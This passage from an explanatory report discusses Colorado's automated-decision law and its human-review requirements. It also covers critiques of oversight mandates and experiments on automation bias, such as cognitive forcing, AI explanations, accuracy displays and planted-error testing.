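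The attorney general's office had considered other kinds of proof, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, set out two possible standards. The first would have accepted evidence that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the software's output, which would have rewarded employers for using cognitive forcing. Such a record is strong evidence only if the final decision matches it, since doctors in the heart-sound trial often gave a right answer and then abandoned it. The second standard was based on independent review, authority and knowledge of the subject. The adopted list, as Staney describes it, is closer to the second but adds time, which neither proposal included.

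The recruiter's employer would struggle to rebut the presumption. It has no evidence of independent review for the 180 applications nobody opened. If the recruiter glanced at all 200, the employer would have to argue that 18 seconds was all the time reasonably necessary to assess an applicant.

### What happens when the employer cannot rebut it

If the employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law covers the decision, so the employer must notify applicants that it uses the software. It must also send rejected applicants an explanation of the software's role within 30 days, and they can then ask for a human review. Failing to rebut the presumption is not itself a violation, and the recruiter may still go through 200 applicants in an hour.

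The statute applies its demanding standard to this later review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". Under the attorney general's rules, the employer must finish the review within 45 days and may not use AI to assist with it.

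Reviewing cases only on request takes much less time than reviewing all of them properly. If 19 of the 190 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would need nine and a half hours, compared with 100 hours to review all 200 applicants. But the 171 who didn't ask would remain rejected even if the software had ranked them badly, and people who don't know how they compare with other applicants can't easily tell whether they have reason to complain. The job may also no longer be available by the time the review is over.

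The August draft of Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) called for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The employer should protect the reviewer from retaliation, and the reasons should address the applicant's evidence instead of reciting the software's general logic. The draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, so rubber-stamping would not qualify.

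In one less demanding example in the draft, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold alone determines the decision. But software that ranks job applicants can work exactly as its designers intended and still undervalue someone with an unusual career.

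The statute also requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft rules, companies had to weigh the harm to the person, whether it could be reversed, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers, and they bore the burden of proof. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also specify when a company may decline a request. An employer with 190 rejected applicants for one vacancy might well try to use this exception.

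The law doesn't cover software that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, provided it doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. If the recruiter's software replaced its ranking with a three-line summary of each CV, the employer might avoid the presumption. But a recruiter with 18 seconds would probably read only the summary, and a summary that left out an applicant's best qualification could do as much damage as a low score.

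### Objections from business and California's narrower rule

Business groups think the presumption covers too much. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, pointed out that California's rules apply only where technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Those rules start on the same day as Colorado's, but *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

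Like Article 22, California's rules exempt decisions with enough human involvement, but they define what counts. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn's guide, *California’s ADMT Rules Under the CCPA*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who spends three minutes reading each of the top 20 applications might meet these conditions for those 20, but not for the 180 unread applications, because the recruiter considered no other information about them.

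The Colorado rules also leave employers little time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties begin. The attorney general's office had instead offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding and that the office had published no figures on what compliance would cost.

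Enforcement will be limited at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney wrote on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Two arguments that oversight laws do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most assume people can provide oversight that they usually can't. He argues that such policies may be worse than useless because they give officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial system. When the system fails, its makers and the officials who chose it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

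In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, with oversight that existed mainly in name. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a say. Under such a rule, the employer would need to test whether recruiters with 18 seconds can recognise a badly ranked applicant. If the recruiters can't, the employer could not present them as a safeguard.

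In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator who oversees an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director arguably treated that officer this way.

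Oversight laws could make such blame easier to assign. Colorado's August draft would have required a record of each requested review, with the reviewer's name, training and written reasons. An employer accused of discrimination could use these records to blame an individual. But the draft would also have required timestamps, and a record of 200 decisions in an hour would be good evidence against whoever set the workload. Colorado's law places its duties on the companies that make and use the software, not on the recruiter.

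### The case for keeping the duties

If these duties were abolished, employers could still rank applicants by software, but rejected applicants would lose the right to have a person review the decision, and with it a way to correct mistakes that the system's designers never anticipated. Even a vague promise of human review can give a court something to enforce, as in the lawsuit over Cigna's bulk denials. Legislators can also make the promise more precise, as some states have done for insurance.

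Poor review is also avoidable. Workers on the Allegheny hotline, who had time, authority and access to the original records, corrected many scores that were too low. Many of the reviewers who failed lacked at least one of these. A law can require organisations to provide all three. Without such a law, a recruiter who complains about having 18 seconds per applicant has little bargaining power.

Green's objection is hardest to answer where a law treats the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard in itself. Article 14 carries some of this risk, because assigning a trained person is part of complying with it. Colorado's presumption carries less, because the employer gets credit for the recruiter only if it can produce evidence of a real review. Where reviewers would have too little time or no independent information to review the output properly, a legislator would do better to follow Green and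 require proof that the system is safe to use without a reviewer.

Time, authority and information don't guarantee a good review. Pathologists with all three sometimes replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one. An employer could rebut Colorado's presumption with impeccable records even if its recruiters followed the ranking nearly every time it was wrong. Neither Article 14 nor Colorado's statute expressly requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. An employer could do this by placing a few strong applications near the bottom of the list and counting how many its recruiters pick out.

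## Experiments on interface changes meant to reduce over-trust

Laws that require real human review mostly leave the design of the reviewer's screen to organisations. Researchers have tested several changes that might reduce over-trust, such as hiding the machine's answer at first or explaining it. Many of these changes affect how often people accept the machine's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

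### The effort of disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment with company emissions reports in which 2,784 online workers each checked ten figures that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers chose the figures themselves to control which were wrong. Some workers could flag a wrong figure with a click, while others also had to type the correct one. The researchers scored the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

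Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. That can still do harm, because a missed error stays in the data, while a false flag only makes someone recheck a correct figure.

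The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags, so that disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing. This requires extra staff. A job centre could similarly let a counsellor flag a doubtful profile with one click and ask a colleague to correct it.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference either. The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

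### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates sensitivity from the threshold, or criterion, which an accuracy figure mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell one kind of case from another, and the threshold is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes.

Suppose that a forensic analyst decides whether files match a suspect. Let *H* be the share of true matches that the analyst accepts and *F* the share of false matches that the analyst accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

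sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A threshold of zero favours neither answer, and a negative one means the person says yes readily. The two analysts in this invented example are equally sensitive.

| Analyst | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy if half the matches are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
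| Lower threshold | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

The two analysts have nearly the same accuracy, but the one with the lower threshold accepts half of the false matches, compared with less than a third for the other.

The same method works when "yes" means accepting a machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares how often people who at first disagreed with an AI then accepted its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. If reviewers only become more reluctant to accept advice, their catch rate and their false override rate both rise. To catch more errors without overturning more right answers, they have to become more sensitive, meaning better at telling right advice from wrong. In the emissions experiment, the typing requirement made people more willing to accept a figure, right or wrong.

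### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

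Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
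| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-trust, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy either. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that people became more willing to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones, although the five-point difference could be due to chance.

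If those figures are right, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

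Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worst when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system most. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, forcing significantly improved performance on the AI's errors only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. A 30-second wait adds 100 minutes to a day with 200 cases, and a recruiter with 18 seconds per applicant could not use it.

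Answering first did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial from over-trust. Computer scientists at Harvard's engineering school propose a system that adapts its support to the person and the situation instead of giving everybody the same kind. They found that choosing the support by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, helped people make more accurate decisions.

### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

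A more thorough change is to remove the recommendation. In a hypothesis-driven design, the system helps people explore the evidence for different answers without telling them which to choose. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this design with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme linked some of them. Some got no help, and the others got different forms of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

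Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation did not prevent this drop. Without a recommendation, the threshold stayed close to that of people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task performed better, but their thresholds were no more stable.

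Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because comparing accuracy would not reveal it. In a criminal investigation, it could lead to more false accusations. In the word puzzles, however, it may have done no harm. In their statistical model, the starting threshold was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them slightly towards neutral.

Participants with the hypothesis-driven design were not measurably more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9. The extra time might be justified where a false positive is much worse than a false negative, as when police identify a suspect.

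### Explanations that people can check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI has reasoned badly, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

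Fluent explanations from language models can also increase reliance on an AI both when it is right and when it is wrong. Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) found this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, where they varied how persuasive the explanations were. None of the versions meaningfully improved accuracy over showing only the AI's prediction.

Explanations can also make people reject more of an AI's answers without making them better at judging which ones are wrong. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words about gender, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate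 than the others.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and Jörke, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Checking whether a highlighted path hits a wall, for example, takes much less work than finding the way out. If the explanation is as hard to check as the maze is to solve, accepting the AI's answer is still the easiest option.

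*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. The AI alone scored 60%. Explanations from human experts raised the score only to 55.5%, and showing the AI's estimated probabilities did not help. Explanations may have worked well here because each LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it, so readers could compare the explanation with the question. Even so, they reached the right answer in only 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

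In a 2026 study covered by Digital Health Insights, explanations from a language model made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether their diagnoses were right, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion. The explanations did not significantly improve the diagnoses beyond what the AI's prediction alone achieved.

### The Harvard experiment with real applications

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues from Harvard Business School and other institutions tested AI explanations with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. The screeners decided whether each entry met a minimum standard without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written reason.

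Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. On factual criteria, the AI's written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it. On criteria that depended on opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Screeners can check a factual reason against the application more easily than a plausible opinion. Experts were as susceptible as the volunteers.

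When the AI rejected something on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more while considering the rejection were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had written reasons to examine. This suggests that closer reading helped people challenge the AI, but the researchers did not assign people to read closely, so some may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

Two versions of the same study differ on whether AI recommendations with written reasons were better than no AI at all. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and reported that recommendations improved on human screening, with or without written reasons. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a newer version reports that only recommendations without reasons improved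 decisions, and that written reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, the reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI but didn't improve decisions compared with a recommendation alone. The comparison with the panel can't show which projects would have succeeded, and the experts might also have disagreed about an unusual idea.

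MIT Solve has since used an AI tool to screen more than 2,900 applications. It estimates that manual screening would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes per application, and says the tool halved that time while maintaining quality. MIT Solve also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas.

### Saying how reliable the machine is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested whether people use an AI better if they know its accuracy. Participants judged whether statements were lies and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI with either higher or lower accuracy. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy avoided losses in accuracy by relying on it less, and they gained from its advice overall, while those who did not know relied on it more without becoming more accurate.

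A high accuracy figure may also give people a reason to stop checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment described by the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess CVs with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system put in less time and effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. Because he varied both the quality of the AI and what recruiters knew about it, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of displaying an accuracy figure.

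A system's overall accuracy can also differ from its accuracy on the kind of case on the screen, as it did for the loan officer in Jovchevski and colleagues' example. Suppose the officer's system is right about 94% of 900 applicants with regular salaries and 54% of 100 applicants with irregular incomes. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it does little better than chance on the second group. If the screen displayed the 54% figure for that group, the officer would know which cases to examine.

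Estimating such a figure requires enough past cases with known outcomes. If the bank had only 20 similar applicants, an observed accuracy of 54% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 32% to 76%. The bank would also never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

### Fake threats in airport X-ray images

Airports plant fake threats to keep baggage screeners attentive and measure their performance. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, a message reveals that it was fake. If the screener lets the bag through, a message points out the miss. Supervisors can use the results to calculate each screener's catch rate, since real bombs are too rare to use for this.

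People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who review an accurate AI's decisions face a similar problem, since nearly all of those decisions are correct.

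Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that when targets were rare, people had a higher threshold for reporting one but were no less sensitive to them. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, so an airport that uses this method should expect to search more harmless bags.

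Planted cases can measure performance in medicine too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%. The planted cases were too rare to change how the radiologists worked, so the study supports planting errors to measure performance but not to improve it, and the same is true of Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

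Planting fake cases works less well where designers cannot make them convincing. A weapon looks much the same in any bag, but a believable wrong benefit decision needs a whole invented file. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes instead of the errors. An organisation needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it, and enough planted cases to measure the catch rate usefully. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of about ±14 percentage points.

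### People who do not simply defer

Some professionals mostly ignore a machine's advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) reports an experiment on human oversight conducted for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one.

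The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Centre that ran the study, reported that these overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The Lab later reported (2025) that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. Both findings can be true if the overseers seldom followed either kind of AI. A fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

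These professionals did not need a general warning against over-trust, because more scepticism would have led them to reject fair recommendations along with unfair ones, leaving more of the decisions to their own prejudices. They also had little chance of recognising discrimination by looking at a single applicant, since it usually shows up only when many are compared. An employer would learn more by comparing the AI's recommendations for men and women with similar qualifications.

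In the emissions experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate, whereas sceptical people wrongly flagged more of its correct figures. An interface that makes enthusiasts question the AI more could also make sceptics flag even more correct figures.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of automation bias was weak or absent when experts worked on realistic tasks from their own field. The survey suggests many online participants follow the AI because they have no stake in the answer. That may explain some of the laboratory results, but the pathologists who moved towards the AI's wrong estimates were experts doing a familiar task.

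### Evidence from real work

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices. The table compares findings from real work with findings from other settings.

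| Change | Evidence from real work | Evidence from other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Making it easier to reject an answer | None in the studies described here | More errors caught, but more false flags |
| Forcing people to think first | None in the studies described here | Less over-trust, with no overall gain in accuracy |
| Removing the recommendation | None in the studies described here | A steadier threshold, but slower decisions |
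| Adding written reasons | More compliance and no better decisions at MIT Solve | Helpful when people can easily check them |
| Stating the machine's accuracy | None that isolates the effect | Less harmful reliance in lie detection |
| Planting known errors | Measures misses in airports and breast screening | Bursts of practice with feedback reduce misses |

The field evidence on written reasons comes from one organisation and one competition. Airports have used fake threats for years, but real attacks are too rare to show whether the practice helps screeners find real bombs.

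An organisation can test a new design on its own reviewers without first settling these questions in general. It could give the design to a randomly chosen half of them, plant the same errors in both groups' work, and compare how many each group catches. It would also need to count how often each group overturns correct answers, because otherwise a design that only made people more suspicious would look like a success.
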